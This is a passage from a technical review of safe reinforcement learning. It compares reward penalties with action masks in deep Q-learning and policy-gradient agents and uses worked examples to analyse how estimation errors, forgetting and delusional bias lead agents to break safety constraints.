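Their version for deep Q-networks, Safe DQN, starts with a high λ and multiplies it by 0.95 whenever no recent episode has exceeded the budget, down to a fixed minimum. The agent therefore starts out cautious and relaxes, whereas one whose multiplier starts at zero becomes strict only after violations. On a grid with pits and a cost limit of 2, Safe DQN kept its expected cost within the limit after about 1,000 episodes. Two earlier methods, which estimate future cost to turn the budget into limits on single decisions, did not. The researchers attribute the difference to the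 running total, which the agent knows exactly. The total covers only past costs, though, and Safe DQN has no separate estimate of future costs, so it learns about them only through the penalised reward.

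## Penalties and masks compared in trained neural networks

In tabular Q-learning, a penalty lowers the value of one action in one state, and a mask makes the values of forbidden actions irrelevant. Both effects depend on each Q-value having its own table entry. A neural network computes all its Q-values from the same weights, so a penalty can also lower values that were already correct, and a forbidden action gets a Q-value from whatever the network has learned about other states.

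### What a large penalty does to a network

The original deep Q-network could not receive a large penalty, because Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. In the three-state example, a penalty of 2.5 is enough for tabular Q-learning because it cuts the reward for crossing from 3 to 0.5, below the reward of 1 for waiting. With this clipping, both rewards become 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer waiting. A penalty above 3 makes the reward for crossing negative, so the agent waits in B. But clipping also makes going right worth 1 instead of 2, the same as going left and waiting, so the agent may still miss the best safe route.

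Clipping also limits the penalty for a single failure to 1. If an unsafe route collects three coins worth 1 each before a crash, it is worth 3 − 1 = 2 without discounting, and raising the penalty above 1 doesn't change this. A designer can get around the limit by letting the episode continue after the failure and repeating the penalty at every step. The repeated penalty adds up to 100 with γ = 0.99 but only 10 with γ = 0.9, which is less than the 18.7 that the bound of Thomas and colleagues requires when failure comes ten steps after the unsafe action.

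Without clipping, the network has to fit targets of very different sizes. Because training minimises squared errors, each experience affects the weights in proportion to its error. If 31 experiences in a batch of 32 have an error of 1 and the other, a violation, has an error of 997, the violation accounts for 97 per cent of the total error. Kalweit and colleagues gave their tabular learner a reward of minus infinity for unsafe states, but note that this can be infeasible with function approximation because the extra variance in the reward makes training unstable. Capping the error used in each update stops one experience from dominating, but the network then takes longer to reach a value of −997.

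A model with two weights can show the side effects. Suppose a car at a junction can cross or wait, and its Q-value for crossing is u on green and u + v on red. Crossing earns 3, minus the penalty if the light is red. Waiting earns 1, and its Q-value is already correct. The episode ends after one action. The model can represent the correct values exactly, with u = 3 and v equal to minus the penalty. Both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the car crosses once on red while exploring. After that it crosses only on green.

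| Penalty | Value of crossing on green after the violation | Green crossings needed before crossing beats waiting | Value of crossing on red once u reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.05 |
| 10 | −0.7 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | −99.7 | 38 | −96.7 |

In a table, the car would need four crossings on green whatever the penalty, and any penalty above 2 would keep it from deliberately crossing on red again. With a neural network, a penalty of 10 is not enough. Learning on green raises the value of crossing on red to 2.3, so the car deliberately runs the next red light and has to be penalised again. A penalty of 1,000 prevents this, but it also makes the car wait at green lights. If the car crosses on green only through random moves, 5 per cent of the time, the 38 crossings it needs take about 760 green lights. A larger penalty therefore reduces violations but slows learning, even far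 above the threshold of 2. Thomas and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied their penalty by hand.

A network can also forget a penalty. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) cites a 2016 finding by Lipton and colleagues that deep agents periodically return to catastrophic states because they forget them under a new policy. An agent that has learned to avoid violations stops collecting examples of them. The old examples eventually drop out of the replay buffer, and updates in similar states can then push the forbidden action's value back up. Lipton and colleagues trained a second model to predict when a catastrophe was close and subtracted its prediction from the reward, so that the warning didn't depend on the Q-values alone.

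### Suppression of actions the agent will need later

Policy-gradient methods, which train a network to output action probabilities directly, can fail in a way similar to the car that waits at green lights. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) study actions that are invalid in most states but essential in a few, such as opening a door. They count an action as invalid if it is unsafe or can't work in the current state. Before the agent reaches a door, every update makes "open door" less likely in the states it visits. Because the network uses the same weights across states, the action also becomes less likely next to the door.

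Their theorem concerns a network that gives each of n actions a score φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, all of which start at 1/n. If action a is invalid in every state visited during the first T updates, its probability in an unvisited state s* satisfies

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \;\le\; \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \eta\;\phi(s^*)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[c_\tau(s)\,\phi(s)\big]$$

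Here η is the learning rate, and the expectation runs over visited states. The factor c_τ(s) is the action's current probability in state s multiplied by how much worse it is there than the policy's average. The proof has three steps:

1. In every visited state, some valid action is better than a, so the expected update lowers the score of a.
2. The update changes w_a, which every state uses. The score in s* therefore falls too, provided its features overlap with those of the visited states.
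3. The changes to all the scores in a state add up to zero. The sum of exponentials under the softmax therefore can't fall below its starting value, and the probability of a shrinks by at least the factor e^(−K_T).

Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but their bound is exponential in K_T, which may grow much more slowly. Each term of K_T contains the action's current probability, so suppression slows as the action becomes rarer. With two actions and identical features everywhere, the probability falls only about as fast as 1/T. The paper also proves that an entropy bonus, a common reward for keeping probabilities spread out, keeps the action's probability above a minimum. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, that minimum is e^(−10,000), which is too small to help in practice, though the bonus may keep the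 probability higher than the proof guarantees.

The drop was still severe in the experiments. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions. One of them, "descend", works only on a ladder and only after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. In Corridor-5, a navigation task from the MiniHack collection with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

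The unmasked agents mostly recovered. After a billion steps of Craftax, the largest of three networks averaged a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, while the smallest averaged 26.9 without and 30.4 with. On a simpler version of the game the differences were small, and the largest network did slightly better without a mask. In Corridor-5, the same network reached the maximum return of 1 after 84 per cent of its training without a mask and 63 per cent with one. Invalid actions in Craftax do nothing and carry no penalty, so these agents suppressed "descend" only because it wasted time. By the logic of the theorem, a penalty would make the action look worse in visited states and speed up the suppression, but the Craftax comparison doesn't test that.

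Only part of the argument carries over to Q-learning. If Q-values are also products of features and weights, an update in state s changes the value of the same action in s* by

$$\Delta Q(s^*,a) = \alpha\,\big(\text{target} - Q(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s)^{\top}\phi(s^*)$$

so low values spread through shared features just as low scores do. The zero-sum step does not carry over, because a Q-learning update changes only the value of the action the agent took. The pressure also stops once the Q-value matches its target, whereas a softmax score has no target and can keep falling. If two states look identical to the network, the value in s* ends up no lower than the action's value in s. That is a mild distortion if the action merely wastes a step and a huge one if it carries a penalty of 1,000.

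The effect on behaviour also differs, because a greedy agent stops choosing an action once its value is slightly below the best, and a further drop doesn't make the action rarer. With ε = 0.1 and 43 actions, random exploration still selects "descend" on about 0.23 per cent of visits, more than 20 times as often as the suppressed policy in Craftax. How quickly the agent then learns depends on how far the value has to rise, so the car needed 38 green crossings in one case and 6 in another.

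A mask also prevents the spread in Q-learning if the agent collects its own data, because the agent never takes the forbidden action and so never trains its value. The problem can return with recorded data, because a masked target only leaves forbidden actions out of the maximum. A recorded experience of crossing on red still trains the value of crossing, which also changes that value on green. Removing such experiences from the buffer avoids this.

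### What a masked network never learns

Suppose the car with the two-weight model trains under a mask that blocks crossing on red. It crosses only on green and learns u = 3. Training leaves v at 0, so the model's value for crossing on red is also 3. If someone removes the mask, the car runs every red light. In a table, the masked entry would have kept its initial value, which a designer could have set low. A network instead estimates the masked action's value from similar states, which are often the states where the action is a good idea.

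Zabounidis and colleagues compared their networks' features in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was not. Under masking, the correlation between the two stayed between about 0.8 and 1, so the network had hardly learned to tell these states apart. Training did not require it to, because the mask already separated valid actions from invalid ones.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on removing a mask. The experiment used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, to train agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a simple strategy game. To act, an agent first selects a map square that holds one of its units. Usually only two squares qualify, so a random choice is valid 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4 × 4 map but only 0.35 per cent on a 24 × 24 map. The mask covered this choice and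 the choice of attack target, but still allowed some other invalid orders.

The researchers compared four ways of handling invalid actions. The first subtracted a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The second, full masking, masked the probabilities both when acting and when updating the policy. The third, "naive" masking, applied the mask when acting but computed the update from the unmasked probabilities. The fourth trained the agent with the full mask and removed it for evaluation. The table gives average returns over four runs of 500,000 steps, where a return of 40 counts as solving the task.

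| Map | Best of the four penalties | Mask | Naive mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

The penalties failed on the larger maps even though the agents responded to them. On the 10 × 10 map, agents with no penalty selected an empty square about 90 times per episode. Agents with a penalty of just 0.01 almost never did, but they harvested almost nothing. With a penalty of 1, the agents received no reward even on the smallest map, which Huang and Ontañón attribute to discouraged exploration. Valid action suppression would produce the same pattern, though they did not measure it. Their program also divided rewards by a running measure of the spread of returns and then clipped them, usually to between −10 and 10, so the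 effective size of a penalty depended on the agent's other rewards.

Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1 per cent of training on every map, but the time to solve the task rose from 9 per cent of training on the smallest map to 18 per cent on the largest. With naive masking, that time rose from 12 to 49 per cent, and the policy changed much more abruptly between updates. Naive masking and choice-only masking in Q-learning both leave the mask out of the update, but they fail for different reasons. The naive update uses probabilities that the agent did not act on, whereas choice-only Q-learning counts rewards that the agent can't collect.

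Huang and Ontañón found the last column encouraging, because agents without their mask still did something useful and far outperformed the penalised ones on the three larger maps. For a safety constraint, the number of invalid actions matters more than the return. On the largest map, these agents selected an empty square about 150 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps. Such an order does nothing in μRTS, but if each one were a safety violation, such as a car running a red light, a return of 17 would not make up for them.

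Agents did worse without the mask in the 2026 experiments than in 2020. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from agents trained on Craftax, the average return fell from between 30 and 46 to −0.9 with all three networks. Each achievement in Craftax earns at least 1 and each lost health point subtracts 0.1, so a return of −0.9 fits an agent that dies without achieving anything. In Corridor-5, returns fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. One likely reason for the difference is that Craftax generates a new world for each game, while the useful squares in μRTS stay in much the same place, so the network can memorise them.

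### Teaching the network what is forbidden

The values of forbidden actions can also be trained without a large penalty. Seurin and colleagues did this in a deep Q-network for environments that reject forbidden actions, such as a robot whose controller blocks commands that would overheat a motor. A rejected action leaves the agent in the same state with a reward of 0, so its target is γ times the best Q-value in that state. With γ = 0.99 and a best value of 1, the target is 0.99. The agent should prefer the better action, but the network's errors can easily exceed the gap of 0.01, so the agent may repeat the rejected action many times.

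Their remedy, the frontier loss, adds a term to the training objective whenever an experience contains a rejected action a⁻. It grows as the following quantity rises above zero:

$$Q(s,a^-) - \min_{a \in M(s)} Q(s,a) + m$$

M(s) is the set of permitted actions and m is a margin, which Seurin and colleagues set to 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1. The term is satisfied only when the forbidden action's value is at least m below that of the lowest-valued permitted action. (Their pseudocode reverses the sign of m in the test that switches the term on, but the formula matches their stated aim.) Once forbidden actions are valued below permitted ones, the maximum in the target never selects a forbidden action, so an ordinary target equals a masked one. Since only the order matters, the values stay within a narrow range.

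The agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so its experience doesn't show all the permitted actions in a state. Seurin and colleagues trained a second network to predict them. Each experience provided a label only for the action the agent had tried, so they trained only the output for that action. When the designer already has a mask, the second network isn't necessary, and training could lower the learned values of all forbidden actions in each sampled state without the agent ever trying one.

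One test of the frontier loss used a maze in which each room has one of five colours. There are 15 actions, three for each colour, and only the three that match the room's colour work. An ordinary deep Q-network reached the exit in about 20 per cent of episodes. When it failed, it had typically learned the actions for one colour and then repeated forbidden actions in the other rooms. With the frontier loss, the agent learned near-optimal behaviour and tried fewer forbidden actions. In a text adventure with 46 possible commands, the ordinary network solved the game about half the time, and adding the frontier loss reduced invalid commands and sped up learning. The baseline in both comparisons received no penalty for rejected actions, so the results show that a deep Q-network needs some signal about rejection, but not that the frontier loss is better than subtracting 0.1 from the reward.

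Zabounidis and colleagues kept the mask during training and added classifiers that predict from the network's internal features whether each action is valid. When the real mask is no longer available, the predictions replace it. The classifier's errors don't all matter equally, so they gave more weight to actions where a wrong prediction would change the policy most. The average returns on Craftax were:

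| Network | Trained without a mask | Trained and run with a mask | Mask removed | Classifier's mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid with a transformer | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

A classifier trained with a standard loss that ignored the policy did much worse, with 21.2 for the hybrid network. The better classifier nearly closes the gap, but its final return is not clearly higher than that of agents that never had a mask. It also offers no guarantee. The paper reports 99 per cent accuracy, and if that figure applies to each action separately, a prediction for 43 actions contains 0.43 errors on average. This is good enough when an error wastes a turn in a game, but when an error means a collision, the predicted mask is better used as a backup for a rule that software can check. The experiments used PPO,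 but a deep Q-network could have the same extra outputs.

### Lane changes on a simulated motorway

Few experiments compare penalties and masks within deep Q-learning, and the most direct is a 2020 lane-changing study by Kalweit and colleagues. Every two seconds the agent keeps its lane or moves one lane left or right, while a separate controller handles speed and distance. The reward is highest when the car travels at its desired speed. The agent should make only safe lane changes, follow a German rule about keeping right when there is enough room, and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds.

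All the agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps from a policy that acted at random. The masked agent used the rules in its targets and when acting, while another used them only when acting. A third lost reward for lane changes and for driving in lanes further left. A fourth had extra terms in its training objective that pulled the Q-values of forbidden actions towards zero. For each of the last two, the researchers tried 50 random settings of the weights, picked the setting with the fewest violations among those where the agent still changed lanes, and trained an agent with it for 2.5 million updates. They repeated the final training ten times and tested the agents in traffic with 20 to 80 vehicles.

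Only the masked agent obeyed all the rules at every step, and it also drove close to its desired speed. The agents with penalties were either fast with many violations or slow with few, and their results varied widely between runs. The agent with choice-only masking did worst, because it never changed lanes in any run. The comparison covers only comfort and keeping right, not collisions, because the penalised agents also had a mask that blocked unsafe lane changes when they acted.

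The penalties also didn't match the rules. The rule on keeping right depends on the gaps in traffic, but the penalty grew with the lane number even when moving right was impossible. The comfort rule only limits lane changes, but the penalty applied to every one, including the first. An agent that minimised these penalties would stay in the right-hand lane behind a lorry. A fairer test would have subtracted reward exactly when a rule was broken, but Kalweit and colleagues did not run one. The extra terms in the training objective are also flawed, because pulling a Q-value towards zero discourages an action only when the other values are positive. They are positive with this reward, but would not be in a task where every step gives a negative reward.

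The researchers also used the masked method to train an agent on about 20,000 steps from recordings of German motorways, then tested it in the simulator. It performed as well as the agent trained on simulated data with 20 to 40 vehicles, but worse with 50 or more. It still outperformed the agent with choice-only masking trained in the simulator.

### A mask enforced by a penalty

The boundary between the two approaches is less clear for language models, which write their actions as text. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to play chess. The prompt lists the permitted moves, and an answer outside the list earns a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. The model can still write a forbidden move, so the list acts as a mask only as far as the penalty deters such moves. Zhang and colleagues point out that an infinite penalty would amount to a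 hard mask, because the best policy would then give forbidden moves zero probability.

That is true of the best policy, but their training method, GRPO, would have trouble learning from such a penalty. GRPO, which isn't a form of Q-learning, samples a group of eight answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of the eight incurs a very large penalty, its scaled reward is about −2.6 however large the penalty is, so the penalty doesn't overwhelm the update. But the differences between the other seven shrink as the penalty grows, because permitted moves earn only between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 1, two permitted moves whose rewards differ by 0.5 are about 1 apart after scaling. With a penalty of 1,000 they are 0.0015 apart, so the model learns almost nothing about which move is better.

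The study's main experiment uses the list to make the model explore. If none of the eight answers contains a chess engine's top-rated move, the program removes the moves already tried from the list and samples again, for up to four rounds. On 10,000 held-out puzzles, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with this method beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. Moves in complete games also improved. The comparison models had the same penalty for illegal moves, so the experiment shows that shrinking the list helps but doesn't test whether a hard mask would do better than a penalty.

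### Using both

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared masks with two ways of correcting an unsafe action after the agent proposes it. One replaces the action with a safe one, and the other moves it to the nearest safe one. They tested all three methods with five learning algorithms on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small simulated drone. No method led to a violation, as expected given a correct model. Replacement performed best on average, and subtracting a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved learning further.

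The lower ranking of masks is weak evidence about agents with a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a mask that shrinks the range of actions to a box with the same centre, which can exclude many safe actions. A mask over a finite list can permit exactly the actions that pass the check. The result on penalties is more relevant, because the penalty has a different purpose when something else blocks unsafe actions. It no longer has to exceed a threshold to keep the agent safe, and only has to teach the agent which actions to stop proposing.

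One of their schemes for storing experience suits Q-learning well. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the replay buffer stores both the safe action taken instead, with the reward it earned, and the unsafe action, with the same outcome minus a penalty. In the three-state example, one blocked attempt to cross therefore gives the agent data on both waiting and crossing. A penalty of 0.1 separates the values of the two actions in a table, but a network's errors could close that gap. A penalty of 0.5 would leave more room for error and still keep the targets in a narrow range.

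## How estimation errors lead an agent to break its own constraint

How much estimation error an agent can tolerate without breaking its constraint depends on how the constraint affects its choice of action. An agent trained with penalties avoids an unsafe action only while its Q-value for that action is lower than its Q-value for some safe action. An agent that limits a learned cost value avoids an unsafe action only while the estimated cost is above the limit. Under a correct mask, no error in the Q-values can make the agent take an unsafe action.

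### Reward errors under a correct mask

With crossing masked in B, going left from A is worth 1 and going right is worth 2. If the agent's estimates are 1.6 for left and 1.5 for right, it goes left, waits in B and earns 1 instead of 2. Larger errors don't reduce its return further, because the mask allows only waiting in B.

The loss has a ceiling in general too. Suppose the Q-value of every permitted action is within ε of its true value. The agent may overrate a poor action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so the action it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best permitted action. If it makes the worst such mistake at every step, it loses at most

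$$2\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and errors of 0.1, this comes to 20, which could be most of the agent's return, but the agent still obeys the rule.

### Errors under a penalty

A penalised agent compares the unsafe action with the safe ones, so errors can change the order. Let a be the best action in state x, assumed safe, let u be an unsafe action, and write Q̂ for the estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, then

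$$\hat Q(x,a) - \hat Q(x,u) \;\ge\; \big[\,Q(x,a) - Q(x,u)\,\big] - 2\varepsilon$$

The expression in square brackets is the action gap of u, the difference in true value between the best action and u. If the gap is larger than 2ε, the left side is positive and a greedy agent never picks u. If it is smaller, whether the agent picks u depends on the direction of the errors.

In the three-state example with a penalty of 2.5, waiting in B is worth 1 and crossing is worth 0.5. The gap is 0.5, so the agent still waits if each estimate is off by less than 0.25. Errors of 0.3 can reverse the choice. If the agent underestimates waiting by 0.3 and overestimates crossing by 0.3, it values them at 0.7 and 0.8, so it crosses. If both estimates are 0.3 too high, it still waits.

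Raising the penalty p widens the gap in B, which is p − 2, so with a penalty of 12 the agent still makes the right choice if the errors are below 5. This works well in a table. In a neural network, the errors may grow with the penalty because the network has to fit larger targets. If the errors are a fraction k of the penalty, the condition becomes p − 2 > 2kp. With k = 0.1, any penalty above 2.5 is enough. With k = 0.4, the penalty has to exceed 10, and with k at 0.5 or more, no penalty guarantees the right choice.

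Even a heavy penalty can leave only a small gap between the values of the safe and unsafe actions when failure is unlikely or far away. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the unsafe action's value by only about 0.5 if failure follows once in 2,000 uses, or if failure is certain but comes 72 steps later with γ = 0.9. If the two actions are otherwise equally good, the agent has no more room for estimation error than it had in B with a penalty of 2.5.

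Errors also make risky states look better than they are, because the target uses the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Suppose the two estimates in B have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a penalty of 2, crossing and waiting are equally good, and the target for going left is 0.28 too high on average. With a penalty of 2.5 the average excess is 0.10, and with a penalty of 12 it is almost zero, because crossing almost never has the higher estimate. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats the action gap as a central factor in this bias.

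### Taking the minimum of noisy costs

With a learned cost value, the dangerous errors are those that make harm look smaller than it is. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace many violations to such errors. Their argument begins with a Q-learning agent that has exceeded its cost budget and therefore updates its cost values with the lowest cost available in the next state. If each estimate has an error e_b that averages zero, then

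$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_b \big(Q_c(y,b) + e_b\big)\Big] \;\le\; \min_b Q_c(y,b)$$

The inequality holds because the lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for the truly safest action, and that estimate is right on average. For actions with equal true costs and independent normal errors, the size of the bias depends on the number of actions:

| Number of actions | Average underestimate, in standard deviations |
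|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 18 | 1.82 |

If four actions each have a true cost of 0.6 and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest estimate averages 0.39. A limit of 0.5 then seems easy to meet, although all four actions exceed it.

The bias can build up along a route, since each target contains an estimate that is already too low. If each minimum along an endless route adds another 0.2 of underestimation, the estimated cost at the start is too low by 0.2 × γ/(1 − γ), or 19.8 with γ = 0.99. In a table, random errors average out with enough visits and a falling learning rate, but a neural network can keep its errors however long it trains.

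Many agents don't take this minimum. The cost update given earlier uses the action that the agent's policy takes next, and if the policy ignored cost estimates, the bias would disappear. But a policy with a multiplier looks for actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, so it favours errors in both. Suppose n actions are equally good and equally harmful, and every estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. Let m be the figure in the table above for n actions. For the action with the highest value of Q̂ − λQ̂_c, the average errors are

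$$\text{reward too high by } \frac{m\,\sigma}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}, \qquad \text{cost too low by } \frac{m\,\sigma\,\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

With four actions and a multiplier of 1, the agent overestimates the reward and underestimates the cost by 0.73 standard deviations each. With a multiplier of 3, the figures are 0.33 and 0.98, so a larger multiplier shifts some of the bias from the reward to the cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes the same two biases in agents with continuous actions.

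*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) states that multiplier methods are highly susceptible to errors in estimated cost. One reason is that some of them use the estimate to adjust the multiplier. Suppose the agent in the three-state example has a budget of 0.5 crossings per episode but estimates the cost of a crossing at 0.8 instead of 1. The multiplier stops rising once the estimated cost per episode is 0.5, which happens when the agent crosses in 62.5 per cent of episodes. An algorithm that counts actual crossings, like the one in the earlier worked example, would keep raising the multiplier.

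### Choosing the best-paid action that seems safe

With a learned mask, an unsafe action stays blocked if the error in its estimated cost is smaller than the distance between its true cost and the limit. Crossing has a true cost of 1, so with a limit of 0.5 it stays blocked for any error below 0.5. Unlike the condition for a penalty, this condition doesn't depend on the reward gained by crossing.

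The difficulty is that the agent has many actions to choose from. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, an unsafe action with a true cost of 1 passes a limit of 0.5 about 5 per cent of the time. With ten such actions and independent errors, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If each unsafe action independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing the safety check, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 92 per cent. With ten unsafe actions, each would have to pass only about 0.5 per cent of the time to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

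Unsafe actions often earn more reward than safe ones, which is why the agent needs a constraint. If all ten unsafe actions in this example earn more, the agent takes one whenever the estimated cost of at least one falls within the limit. The cost estimates are unbiased on average over all the actions, but an unsafe action passes only when its cost is underestimated, so the estimates for those that pass average 0.38 for a true cost of 1.

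Independent errors are close to the worst case. A network estimates the cost of every action in a state from the same features, so its errors will often rise or fall together. If they always did, the mask would clear either all ten actions or none, and the probability would fall back to 5 per cent.

An agent that keeps learning from its own experience also corrects some of these errors. If it estimates the cost of crossing at 0.4 and crosses once, a learning rate of one half raises the estimate to 0.7, and the mask blocks crossing from then on. The agent can't correct an overestimate that blocks a safe action, because it never tries blocked actions. When the estimates are stored in a table, the errors that remain after long training should therefore be mostly overestimates, but correcting each underestimate takes at least one violation.

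An agent that learns only from recorded data doesn't get even this correction. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng et al., 2025), which deals with continuous actions, warns that the learned policy can move away from the recorded behaviour to actions whose values it has only extrapolated. Its method therefore keeps the policy close to that behaviour, and it also trains the cost estimate pessimistically.

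Restricting exploration with the same cost estimate doesn't help much. Li and colleagues limit the expected cost of each exploratory step, but they acknowledge that the limit isn't effective while the estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

### How one wrong cost changes earlier choices

A wrongly allowed action also changes what the agent does before it reaches the danger. Suppose the agent in the three-state example has exact reward values, uses a masked target and allows only actions with an estimated cost of at most 0.5. Its only error is in the estimated cost of crossing.

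| Estimated cost of crossing | Permitted in B | Value of left in A | Estimated cost of left | Choice in A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | wait | 1 | 0 | right | earns 2 |
| 0.6 | wait | 1 | 0 | right | earns 2 |
| 0.4 | cross or wait | 3 | 0.4 | left | crosses |

An error of 0.4 has no effect on the agent's behaviour. An error of 0.6 makes the mask allow crossing in B, so the masked target for going left becomes max(3, 1) = 3, and the agent sets out for B. The limit in A doesn't prevent this, because the cost of going left is computed from the same wrong estimate.

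The penalised agent with errors of 0.3 also crosses if it starts in B, but from A it values going left at only 0.8 and still goes right. With a penalty, the value passed back is off by only the size of the error, whereas with a limit it includes the forbidden action's whole reward once the error is large enough to make that action seem within the limit.

In a larger problem, this leads the agent towards the places where its cost estimates are wrong. Suppose 20 routes lead from A, each to a different junction like B, and the mask wrongly permits crossing at each junction with a probability of 5 per cent. An agent that picks a route at random will find crossing permitted 5 per cent of the time. But there is a 64 per cent chance that the mask wrongly permits crossing at one or more of the junctions, and an agent that picks the most valuable route will then go to one of them.

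In a table with a learning rate of one half, the single error at B has a limited effect. The agent crosses once, which raises the estimated cost to 0.7. On its next trip it goes left again because the value of going left is still 3, but now it can only wait. That value then falls to 2, equal to the value of going right, and one more trip to the left would lower it to 1.5.

### Values that no single policy can earn

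*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes an error called delusional bias, which arises even without noise. Each Q-learning target is calculated using a particular next action, but there may be no single setting of the network's weights that produces all of these actions. The agent then learns from values that none of its possible policies can achieve.

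Their example has four states in a row. "Go" moves the agent to the next state and earns 2 when taken in the last one. "Stop" ends the episode, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and takes the agent to state 4 with a probability of 0.1. There is no discounting, and the model has two weights:

| State | Value of "go" | Value of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8w₁ | w₂ |
| 2 | 0.8w₁ | 0 |
| 3 | −w₁ | 0 |
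| 4 | −w₁ | w₂ |

Going all the way would earn 2, but the model can't represent that policy, because "go" has the higher value in state 2 only if w₁ is positive and in state 3 only if it is negative. The best policy the model can represent, given by w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 0.5, stops in state 1 and goes in state 4, for an average of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Q-learning doesn't find those weights. With half of its actions random, it settles near w₁ = −0.235 and w₂ = 0.279, stops in both states and earns 0.3. The update for going in state 2 causes the conflict. Its target is the value of going in state 3, which is attractive only if w₁ is negative, but raising the value in state 2 towards that target pushes w₁ up. As a result, w₁ ends up too close to zero for "go" to have the higher value in state 4.

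More data doesn't solve this. A larger network can represent more combinations of actions, but any network of fixed size can't represent some of them. Lu and colleagues also ran ten trials of ordinary methods on each of two small grids with random features. In 19 of the 20 trials, the resulting policies had an expected value of zero, although a corrected method found policies close to the best possible. Random features are an unusually poor way to describe a grid, and Lu and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in practice.

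The correction proposed in *Non-delusional Q-learning and value-iteration* (2018) records which actions each value depends on and discards values whose actions conflict. Checking for conflicts is quick for linear models but NP-hard for neural networks, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the algorithm was too complex for immediate use on interesting problems. *ConQUR* (2020) addresses the problem for deep Q-learning.

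*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) shows that learning can fail even if the model can represent the best policy, and in some cases even if it can also represent that policy's values exactly. These failures come from alternating between estimating a policy's values and switching to the actions that look best. They can occur even if the estimates come from complete episodes instead of targets containing other estimates.

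None of these examples includes a safety constraint, but a small change to the three-state example shows how delusional bias could cause a violation. Suppose waiting in B gives a reward of 2.5, so the best safe route is to go left and wait. If the network can't represent both going left in A and waiting in B, the target for going left may still include the 2.5. The agent could then go left and cross, even though going right is safe and worth 2. If a mask leaves only "wait" in B, the agent can't cross, whatever the network's limits.

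### Dangers the agent stops seeing

Training can erase a network's learned estimate of an action's cost, just as it can erase a learned penalty. Once the agent avoids the action, it collects no new data to correct the estimate, while updates for other states keep changing it.

The two-weight model of the car at a junction shows how this affects cost estimates. Let the estimated cost of crossing be u on green and u + v on red. The true costs are 0 and 1, both weights start at 0, the learning rate is one half and the limit is 0.5. One crossing on red raises each weight to 0.5, so the estimate for red is 1, its true cost. The car then crosses only on green, which brings u back to 0 and lowers the estimate for red to 0.5. That is within the limit, so the car may run a red light again. After this second violation and more crossings on green, the estimate for red settles at 0.75 and crossing on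 red stays blocked.

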